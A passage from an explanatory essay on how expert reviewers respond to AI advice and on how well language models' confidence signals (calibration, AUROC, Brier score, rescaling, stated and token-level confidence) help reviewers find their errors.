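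| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Both right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists accepted the AI's right advice in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they had first been wrong (10%), and resisted its wrong advice in 487 of the 569 cases where they had first been right (86%). They missed about 15 chances to correct an error for every right answer they abandoned because of bad advice. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. They would have been right on 79% of the lesions if they had always copied the AI, and on 90% if they had picked the correct side in every disagreement.

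The dermatologists resisted wrong advice 86% of the time because they resisted nearly all advice, so the figure doesn't show skill in spotting bad advice. They changed a wrong answer after right advice 10% of the time and a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time. The rates of accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice add up to just under 96%, slightly less than the 100% that a person would get by switching at random.

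The scoring makes the participants look a bit worse than they were, because Küper and colleagues counted any mark in the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who correctly put a malignant lesion at 62 only had to slide four points, to 58, after wrong advice for her answer to count as wrong. One who started at 35 had to move 26 points after right advice for hers to count as right. On average, participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. Someone at 35 with the AI at 80 would therefore move to about 40, which still counts as wrong. Measured by distance moved, participants did follow right advice more than wrong advice, but the effect was tiny.

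Dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its right advice, but also more of its wrong advice. More experienced dermatologists accepted less of both. Training that makes professionals generally more suspicious or more open may therefore just replace one kind of mistake with the other. To reduce both, professionals need some way to tell which advice is wrong, either from their own knowledge or from a signal that comes with the advice.

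Physicians may underuse language models too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among 50 physicians, the median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. If physicians had accepted most of what it got right, their scores should have risen further. They may also have asked it poor questions and so never seen its best answers, in which case the result reflects how they prompted the model as much as how far they relied on it.

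### When experts do defer

Some experts defer heavily to AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested grades they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

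| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The dermatologists, by contrast, barely moved their markers, and this difference is hard to explain unless the set-up matters a great deal. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and people don't like to reverse themselves. They also knew from the start that the AI was wrong one time in five, whereas the radiologists had just watched theirs get ten right in a row. No experiment here varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

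So some experts defer to advice and others hardly listen, and the same person might well do either depending on how the advice reaches her. Experts reviewing a draft may still be prone to defer, because their task looks more like the radiologists', in that they see the draft before forming their own opinion. A lawyer doesn't list the cases she would cite before reading a finished brief, and a scientist doesn't summarise 80 papers before reading a summary of them. A reviewer could note her own view of the key points before opening the draft, but for a long document that would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

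*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. If the second finding carries over to legal work, a lawyer reviewing a brief would be most inclined to accept the model's claims about whether a case supports the argument, because those claims take the most work to check.

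### Whether the confident wording is to blame

None of these experiments shows that fluent, assured prose makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly. The dermatologists' experiment did not include any prose.

*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, is more directly relevant because its readers judged chatbot text. They had passed a quiz on the subject but still mostly missed the errors, so knowing a subject well enough to pass a test on it does not reliably protect a reader from false statements about it. But a quiz sets a much lower bar than a professional qualification. A quiz question also identifies the fact to consider, whereas a reader of running text has to notice for herself which facts need thought.

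Other studies did vary the chatbot's manner, but with lay people. McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them false information. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* adds that the 477 participants used a fake health assistant that told them, among other things, that ginger could beat chemotherapy. One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its answers out gradually, while the other replied instantly and impersonally. When participants could choose whether to check the information, exactly half did.

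Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness had the opposite effect on people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help. Both results may be right, since small talk is different from politeness. Both are also different from assertiveness, since even a chatty or polite chatbot can express doubt or sound certain. These studies show that a chatbot's manner affects trust, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a model hedged the claims it was likely to get wrong.

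The evidence on programmers is older and more limited. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that a team at Purdue University asked ChatGPT 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of the answers. People were still inclined to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. Current models are far better at programming, so the 52% figure is out of date. People may still respond to the style in the same way, but their opinion of an answer is weak evidence of what a code reviewer does when she can run the program and see it fail.

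Some professionals say that fluent answers influence them. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee family doctors in Germany, 15 of whom used AI daily or several times a week. Most had run into made-up references, contradictions or mistakes. Fourteen said that the clinical decision remained theirs, but seven described plausible-sounding answers as a danger, and three said that such answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. One said that in a hospital you would call the senior physician, but that you are more inclined to ask AI when you are on your own.

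The seventeen interviews show how a doctor can distrust the model in general and still accept a particular answer, but they can't establish how often any of this happens, and people are poor at reporting their own biases. Legal 500's *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026) summarises an article that separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). The trainees had plenty of skepticism. When they verified an answer, they mostly compared it with guidelines or with what they already knew, and one pointed out that noticing a mistake requires some prior knowledge. Others questioned the model about its own answer, which is not an independent check.

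Access to a chatbot may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. In the Romanian newspaper column *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, Dumitrescu (2026) draws this lesson from a study by researchers in Milan, Paris and Rome. If the effect holds for professionals too, it would be especially harmful to review, because a reviewer who knows that she doesn't know something has a reason to look it up. A fluent answer can remove that reason without giving her better grounds for belief.

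### When errors are rare

The participants in these experiments saw wrong advice far more often than most reviewers do. The AI was wrong on 21% of the dermatologists' lesions, on 30% of the radiologists' last 40 mammograms and, for the second Lahore group, on half of the cases. By contrast, GPT-5.1 invented under 7% of its citations in the Princeton study of legal drafting. A lawyer who has looked up 50 citations in a row and found them all real has less reason to be wary of the next one than a physician who has caught two bad recommendations in four.

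After a run of correct claims, a reviewer may check fewer because checking no longer seems worth the effort. If she began by treating every error rate as equally likely, 50 clean checks would bring her estimate of the error rate down to 1 in 52, or about 2%. A ten-minute check with a 2% chance of finding an error looks like a waste of time. Yet at that rate, a new document with 60 similar claims has about a 70% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. Skipping any one check looks reasonable, but a reviewer who skips most of them will miss most of the errors.

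She may also keep checking but look less carefully. In a related effect, people searching images for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Reading a judicial opinion to see whether it supports an argument is a different task, so the effect may be weaker or stronger there. The radiologists' heavy deference came just after ten correct suggestions, which may have contributed to it. But without a second group that skipped those suggestions, we can't tell whether they caused the deference.

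A more accurate model is usually still safer, even if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose 20 claims in 100 are false and the reviewer misses 40% of them, so 8 get through. If a better model makes 2 false claims in 100 and the reviewer, now bored, misses 70% of them, only 1.4 get through on average. The danger is greatest where a single error does serious harm, as with a drug dose, or where a law office takes a long record without errors as a reason to stop checking.

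If a model's confidence signal tracked its errors, they would be concentrated among the claims it flagged. Suppose a draft has 60 claims, 3 of them false, and the model flags 6 claims, including 2 of the false ones. One in three flagged claims is then false, about as high a rate as the radiologists faced, so the reviewer has good reason to stay alert when checking them. The other 54 claims contain one error, so the error rate there drops from 5% to under 2%. That error is harder to find than it would be without the flags, because errors are rarer among the unflagged claims and the absence of a flag suggests that the reviewer can move on.

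## Calibration and discrimination, and which of them review needs

Flags like these help only if the confidence signal behind them is good, and a signal can be good in its calibration or its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. In a calibrated signal, for example, 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks true claims above false ones. A reviewer needs discrimination to decide which claims to check first, and calibration to decide when she can stop checking.

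### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a signal perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p.

Nobody can test this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few claims share the same one. Researchers therefore sort claims into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

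ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total number of claims. If a model gives ten claims a confidence of 90% and seven of them are true, the gap in that bin is 0.2. An ECE of 0 means there is no gap in any bin.

ECE depends partly on where the bins begin and end. It also tends to be too high when each bin holds few claims, as Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of programs that choose from a list of options and attach a probability to each. A worse problem for review is that a model can get a perfect score by attaching its average accuracy to every claim, like the 60% system that Yona and colleagues describe.

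### Discrimination and the ROC curve

Suppose a reviewer flags every claim whose confidence is below some cutoff. If she raises the cutoff, she catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of false claims she catches against the share of true claims she flags, for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve, the AUROC, measures discrimination.

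The area also has a simpler meaning. Pick one true claim and one false claim at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the true one has the higher confidence. Ties get half credit, as Prati and Johari (2026) explain in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*:

AUROC = P(true claim has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

A value of 1.0 means that every true claim gets higher confidence than every false one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average, and uniform confidence always gives 0.5. Below 0.5, false claims tend to get higher confidence than true ones.

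In the brief with 60 citations, 14 were invented, and the model hedged 15, including 11 of the invented ones. Pairing each real citation with each invented one gives 46 × 14 = 644 pairs. Only the invented citation is hedged in 462 pairs, only the real one is hedged in 12, and the other 170 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (462 + 85) / 644, or about 0.85.

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the claims, so it doesn't matter whether the scores themselves are sensible. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE because the confidence models state is often on the wrong scale.

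### Two signals for the same hundred claims

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and a reviewer has time to check 20. Signal A assigns every claim 80% confidence. Signal B assigns 99% to the true claims and 90% to the false ones.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 80 true claims | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in the 20 false claims | 80% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.188 |
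| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| False claims found in 20 checks | 4 on average | 20 |

Signal A has an ECE of 0 because it assigns every claim 80% confidence and 80% of the claims are true. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 1,600 pairs of a true and a false claim are ties. The reviewer has to choose her 20 claims at random, so on average she finds a fifth of the errors.

For signal B, the gap is 0.01 among the true claims and 0.90 among the false ones:

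ECE = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188

This calculation uses ten bins, with 90% at the top of one bin and 99% in the next. With five bins, both values fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.172, although the signal hasn't changed. Signal B is very poorly calibrated by this measure, but the reviewer can find every error by checking the 20 claims with the lowest confidence.

The Brier score, which people often use as an overall grade, can hardly tell the two signals apart. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

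Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her honest estimate, which is an advantage over ECE. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, explains how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of claims at that level that are true, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share true at each level and the share true overall, so it is higher when a signal separates claims into groups with different error rates. Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are true. If 80% are true, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

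| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Signal B | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Signal B separates the claims perfectly, but its poorly calibrated numbers cancel that benefit in the total score. By Siegert's criterion, a useful forecast should score below its uncertainty, so signal B counts as slightly worse than useless. That judgment is fair for someone who has to take the numbers at face value, but wrong for someone who only needs to know which 20 claims to check.

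Resolution alone is not a safe guide either, because it squares differences and so loses their direction. If signal B gave the true claims 90% and the false ones 99%, its resolution would still be 0.160, but its AUROC would be 0 and all 20 claims the reviewer checked would be true.

The AUROC counts all pairs equally, but a reviewer who can make only a few checks sees just the bottom of the list. Suppose one signal puts 10 of the 20 false claims at the very bottom and scatters the other 10 at random among the true ones. Another scatters all 20 among the lowest 60 claims and fills the top 40 places with true ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With 20 checks, the reviewer finds about 11 errors using the first signal and about 7 using the second. With 60 checks, she finds all 20 using the second but misses about four using the first. A developer who wants to help reviewers should therefore also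 report how many errors reviewers would find with a realistic number of checks.

### What rescaling can mend

A developer who has some claims that people have already checked can use them to correct a signal's numbers. Two common methods turn the confidence c into log-odds, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), adjust the log-odds, and turn them back into a probability with the function σ:

temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

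Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

A temperature T above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it away from 50%. Platt scaling can also shift all the log-odds up or down by a constant b.

Temperature scaling can't repair signal B, because a confidence of 90% stays above 50% at any temperature, so the false claims would always look more likely to be true than false. Shen (2026) proves a general version of this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Gemma3-1B, one of the small models Shen tested, answered 25.5% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.687 before rescaling, 0.262 with the best temperature and 0.030 with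 Platt scaling.

Platt scaling also works on signal B. With a = 6 and b = −20.4, 99% becomes 99.92% and 90% becomes 0.07%. The ECE falls from 0.188 to under 0.001, and the Brier score almost to zero. No values of a and b can help signal A, because every claim starts at 80% and the formula gives them all the same output.

Neither method changes how the claims rank by confidence, as long as T and a are positive. The AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays the same too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the whole ROC curve in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, and Shen proves it for every trade-off between the number of answers a user accepts and the error rate among them. A reviewer with time for 20 checks would look at the same 20 claims before and after recalibration. Gemma3-1B's calibration improved greatly, but its AUROC was only 0.516, so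 its confidence was almost no help in finding its errors.

An even starker case comes from *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, in which Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each claim its own confidence. They argue that one number for a whole answer is too coarse, since an answer with a confidence of 0.7 may contain three true claims and a false one. They compared their method with several others, including Platt scaling of the probability that a model gives to its whole answer. The comparison used 1,500 test questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and ten bins for ECE.

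| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unscaled | 0.046 | 0.532 | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.495 | 0.249 |
| Mistral-7B, unscaled | 0.044 | 0.621 | 0.265 |
| Mistral-7B, Platt scaling | 0.010 | 0.621 | 0.250 |

Llama's rescaled confidence has an AUROC of 0.495, so a reviewer who used it to look for errors would do no better than one choosing at random, even though its ECE of 0.013 looks excellent. Its Brier score of 0.249 is about what you would get by saying 50% every time for a model that is right half the time. Abbasli and colleagues write that a calibrated 0.9 reliably means about a 10% expected error, but a calibrated signal this weak can hardly ever reach 0.9.

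Llama's AUROC shouldn't have fallen, even by the small amount from 0.532 to 0.495, because rescaling preserves the ranking, as Abbasli and colleagues write. Another ranking measure in the same table doesn't change. Rounding or a mistake in the evaluation could explain the fall. Both values are close to chance, so the conclusion is the same, and the Mistral rows show exactly the expected pattern. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) also reports small falls in AUROC after rescaling and calls them an inherent cost of recalibrating overconfident models. But a strictly increasing formula can't change the ranking, so something else in the procedure must have caused them.

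Some other methods lose information. Isotonic regression replaces the original confidences with a series of steps, so all claims on the same step are tied. In Shen's tests it reduced about 20 different confidence levels to about 5 on average, and in the worst cases to a single level, which is equivalent to signal A.

Anyone with enough checked examples can make almost any confidence signal look well calibrated. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), on models that interpret the internal workings of other models, reports that rescaling gave nearly every confidence method a low expected calibration error (ECE), even methods that had been more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The calibrator uses the checked examples to estimate how often the model is right, so once those examples exist, the better way to choose between methods is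 AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Improving AUROC requires new information about the claims, such as whether repeated answers agree.

### Knowing when to stop

If the reviewer can make exactly 20 checks, she can ignore the confidence values and check the 20 claims ranked lowest. But often the number of checks isn't fixed in advance, and to decide whether another check is worthwhile, she needs to know how likely the remaining claims are to be wrong.

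If a signal is calibrated, the reviewer can estimate how many errors are left by adding up (1 − confidence) for the claims she hasn't checked. Signal A gives 100 × 0.20 = 20 errors, which is correct but doesn't help her find them. Signal B gives 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.8. If she believes this number and checks the lowest-confidence claims first, she will find three errors in her first three checks and may conclude that she is done, with 17 errors still in the draft.

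To decide about a single claim, she can compare the cost of checking it with the loss she expects if she doesn't. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from an undetected error and C the cost of a check. She should check the claim if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If a check costs $10 and an error costs $5,000, a reviewer can skip a claim only if its chance of being false is below 10 / 5,000 = 0.2%. A claim with a calibrated confidence of 99% has a 1% chance of being false, so skipping it carries an expected loss of $50, five times the cost of the check.

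Dimitriadis and colleagues describe how each such threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed event. Here, checking a true claim wastes $10, while skipping a false one costs $4,990 more than the check would have. The formula assumes that a check always catches the error. If it catches only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to about 0.29%, because a less effective check is worth less.

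Under the rule, a reviewer who takes either signal at face value has to check all 100 claims, at a cost of $1,000, because signal A implies an error risk of 20% and signal B implies at least 1%. Signal B already ordered the claims perfectly, so rescaling couldn't improve the order. But with the rescaled version, she checks only the 20 claims at 0.07% confidence and skips the 80 at 99.92%, which reduces the cost to $200.

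However, she needs a good reason to believe the 99.92%. If the developer fitted the formula to just these 100 claims, the evidence for that figure is 80 true claims in a row. These are enough to rule out an error rate above about 4%, but far too few to establish one below 0.2%.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much evidence she needs. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without an error she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To confirm a rate below 0.2%, she needs about 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 cases without an error.

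| Loss from an error, with $10 checks | Error risk below which she may skip a claim | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 30 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not prove there is no risk, and that it matters how thoroughly the investigators looked. Likewise, if a reviewer glances at 1,500 claims and finds no errors, this shows only that errors visible at a glance are rare.

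Even a good signal may fail this test. If the real error rate is 0.1%, half the allowed level, 1,500 cases have only a 22% chance of containing no error. After one error, she would need about 2,400 cases in total to show that the rate is below 0.2%. The cases also have to resemble the claims she wants to skip, so they should come from the same kind of document and have similarly high confidence. She also can't count ten claims that depend on one misread statute as ten independent cases.

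The test may not take much extra work, though. The reviewer has to check every claim anyway until she has the evidence, so a law office could collect it by recording the model's confidence next to the result of each check. At 60 claims per brief, 25 briefs would be enough if every claim were high-confidence and independent of the others, which is optimistic. The office might also have to start again with a new version of the model.

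A reviewer who sets her confidence cutoff using only the observed error rate will often miss her accuracy target. Brom studied rules that accept answers above a cutoff and are meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy among them. When the cutoff was set where the sample just met that minimum, accuracy fell below it in 147 of 190 evaluations. Picking the cutoff that looks best favours cutoffs that did well in the sample by chance. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which adds a margin for chance, met the minimum in all 190. But when Brom tested rules with such margins on new data, they met the minimum in only four of six cases, and Learn then Test was among the rules that failed.

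The margin can be large when there is little data. Shen used 200 checked questions for each combination of model and task to test whether any group of answers could be certified as having an error rate below a limit. At a limit of 20%, 3 of 22 combinations passed. At 10%, none did, although the best model had an error rate of only 8.1% on the science questions in the later test. A reviewer who needs a limit of 0.2% needs a much stronger guarantee.

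The signal also has to include confidence levels high enough to identify claims the reviewer can skip. If a model never goes above 95%, or gives 95% to half its claims, she can't separate the very safe claims from the rest. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) makes this point about coarse scores, which limit the cutoffs a user can choose. Similarly, if 50 claims tie for the lowest confidence and she can check only 20, she has to choose among them at random.

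### Calibrated on average, wrong in one specialty

Calibration may not help a specialist if it holds only on average. Suppose a medical model gives 1,000 claims a confidence of 95%, and 950 are true. The claims include 800 about general medicine, of which 792 are true, and 200 about drug doses for children, of which only 158 are true. The overall ECE is 0, but a children's pharmacist finds errors in 21% of the claims she reviews, when the model's confidence led her to expect 5%. For a general physician, the model's confidence is too low, since only 1% of the claims he reviews are wrong.

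A cutoff or correction fitted to one set of data can work badly on another. Brom set a cutoff on English data so that the accepted answers would be at least 95% accurate, then used it in 51 other combinations of language and region. The accepted answers reached that accuracy in only 8 of them. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for the model Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Applying the correction from one set to the other would have made the model's confidence much worse calibrated.

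With GPT-4o, Abbasli and colleagues' claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006 on the trivia questions and 0.412 on TruthfulQA. They attribute the higher figure to false claims that the model made with high confidence. That is hard to reconcile with their table, which gives an error rate of only 0.2% among accepted TruthfulQA answers, averaged across cutoffs. If most answers were right, the confidence must have been far too low. The direction of the error matters because underconfidence makes a reviewer waste time on true claims, rather than skip false ones as overconfidence does.

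A developer can correct a model's average confidence in a new field with few checked examples. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a fast way to estimate the uncertainty of models that users can't look inside, tested its method on subjects missing from its training data. About 100 checked examples from the new subject reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. But discrimination was also worse on new subjects, and rescaling did not restore it. A hundred examples are far too few to justify leaving claims unreviewed when an error costs $5,000. The rule of three also applies within subgroups, so an office with ten practice areas would need about 1,500 error-free cases in each.

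A developer also cannot solve the problem by making the groups ever smaller. Splitting children's doses by drug, then by age and by the wording of the question, would eventually leave one claim in each group. That claim would be either true or false, and calibration, as Brom emphasises, is a property of groups. The sensible groups are those that match someone's work, such as the discharge summaries of one hospital department.

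Miscalibration within a specialty affects the decision about when to stop checking more than the order of checking. If a model is 15 points too confident about every claim on children's doses, the least confident claims are still the best place for a pharmacist to start, but she can't rely on the model's stated confidence to decide when the remaining claims are safe to leave unchecked.

Averages can overstate discrimination too. The model in the earlier example hedges every claim about drug interactions, where 30% are wrong, and asserts every claim about unit conversion, where 2% are wrong. If it makes 500 claims of each kind, and each hedge stands for 70% confidence and each assertion for 98%, the signal is perfectly calibrated both overall and within each subject. The AUROC is 0.76 for all 1,000 claims but only 0.5 within each subject.

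## How well current models' confidence tracks their errors

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer by its token probabilities, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its wording. In recent tests, each of these separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in some settings and hardly at all in others. So current models' confidence varies on at least some of these measures, but their wording, which is all that most reviewers see, is often the weakest signal.

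### Token probabilities

A developer who can see the token probabilities still has to turn them into one number per answer. Multiplying them doesn't work for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, whether the answer is right or wrong. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, 2026) tested a refined version of this method on long scientific answers, and its scores fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

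The usual alternative is the geometric mean, which for 1,000 tokens is the 1,000th root of the product and here gives 0.99. But it averages the low probabilities of doubtful facts with the high probabilities of routine grammar. If 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and one token in the name of a case has a probability of 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

In another experiment, Müller and colleagues looked only at the token for the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, consistently put nearly all the probability on one letter, so their confidence barely varied. Among models that write out their reasoning first, the results differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their confidence was also nearly constant. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3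 discussed several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out.

Müller and colleagues conclude that such crowded scores can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong as a general rule, because 0.999 and 0.9999 can still be in the right order, and the study measured calibration, not ranking. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* measured ranking with gpt-oss-120b on three sets of short factual questions. A score based on the geometric mean had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.81, although its ECE on the hardest set was 0.69. These questions were much simpler than the scientific ones, so the two results don't conflict. Token probabilities can still help a reviewer decide which answers to check first, even when they are useless as percentages.

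Token scores also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models four sets of questions and asked for each model's best guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept the guess fixed and computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, in different contexts. The average AUROC was 0.568, barely better than chance, when the guess followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

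The AUROC of the stated probability was 0.702 throughout. A researcher would therefore have favored stated confidence after using the bare question, but token probabilities after using the original prompt. The average token score also rose from 0.15 to 0.73, which made mostly underconfident models overconfident. Most of the change came from the instruction. Even a correct terse guess is probably an unlikely reply to a bare question, because the model would normally answer in a sentence.

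Most professionals can't use token probabilities to judge a model's confidence. *Pinocchio* notes that the companies behind the leading closed models increasingly hide these probabilities from their customers.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, because anyone can ask a model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. In multiple-choice tests, each model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the highest as its confidence. Across all the tests, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

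The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than their accuracy did. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading questions, which most of them answered well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

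The tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and current age, the model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it averaged 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

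On LifeEval, the five reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the six other models. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, stated nearly the same confidence at every difficulty. If a model always states the same confidence, its overconfidence grows by one point for each point the task gets harder. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by 0.996 points, while the reasoning models' grew by an average of 0.168.

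These results probably overstate how well calibrated the reasoning models are, because the wording of a LifeEval question shows how hard it is. A guess that must be right within one year is clearly more likely to miss than one allowed twenty. A citation in a legal brief carries no comparable sign of how likely it is to be wrong.

Other studies have also found that stated confidence is least reliable on hard material. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models had a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The GPT model's gap grew from 11 to 37 points, and the Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 of overconfidence. *BAS* (2026), which tested 12 models on factual, medical and mathematical questions, found that a more accurate model could be more overconfident in its wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, was more accurate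 than a small Mistral model but far more confident in its wrong answers.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
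|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Calibration also varied by specialty. The average expected calibration error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were too confident. Boie and colleagues didn't control for question difficulty or style, so the specialty itself may not be the cause.

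The low ECEs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 don't show that a physician could use their confidence ratings to find errors. If GPT-5 had rated every answer at 91%, its average ECE per specialty would have been only about 0.03, half its real figure, but the ratings would have been useless for choosing which answers to check. An ECE of 0.10 also doesn't necessarily mean confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues claim it does. Their claim holds for a model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time, but a model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE and makes no highly confident errors.

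Studies that measure whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones give mixed results. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in Kim and Kang's study, and GPT-5 reached 0.723 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. On a harder mixture of 20 benchmarks, *Pinocchio* reports only 0.610 for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 together. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models answering long scientific questions kept returning the same few high confidence scores, which had no visible relation to accuracy.

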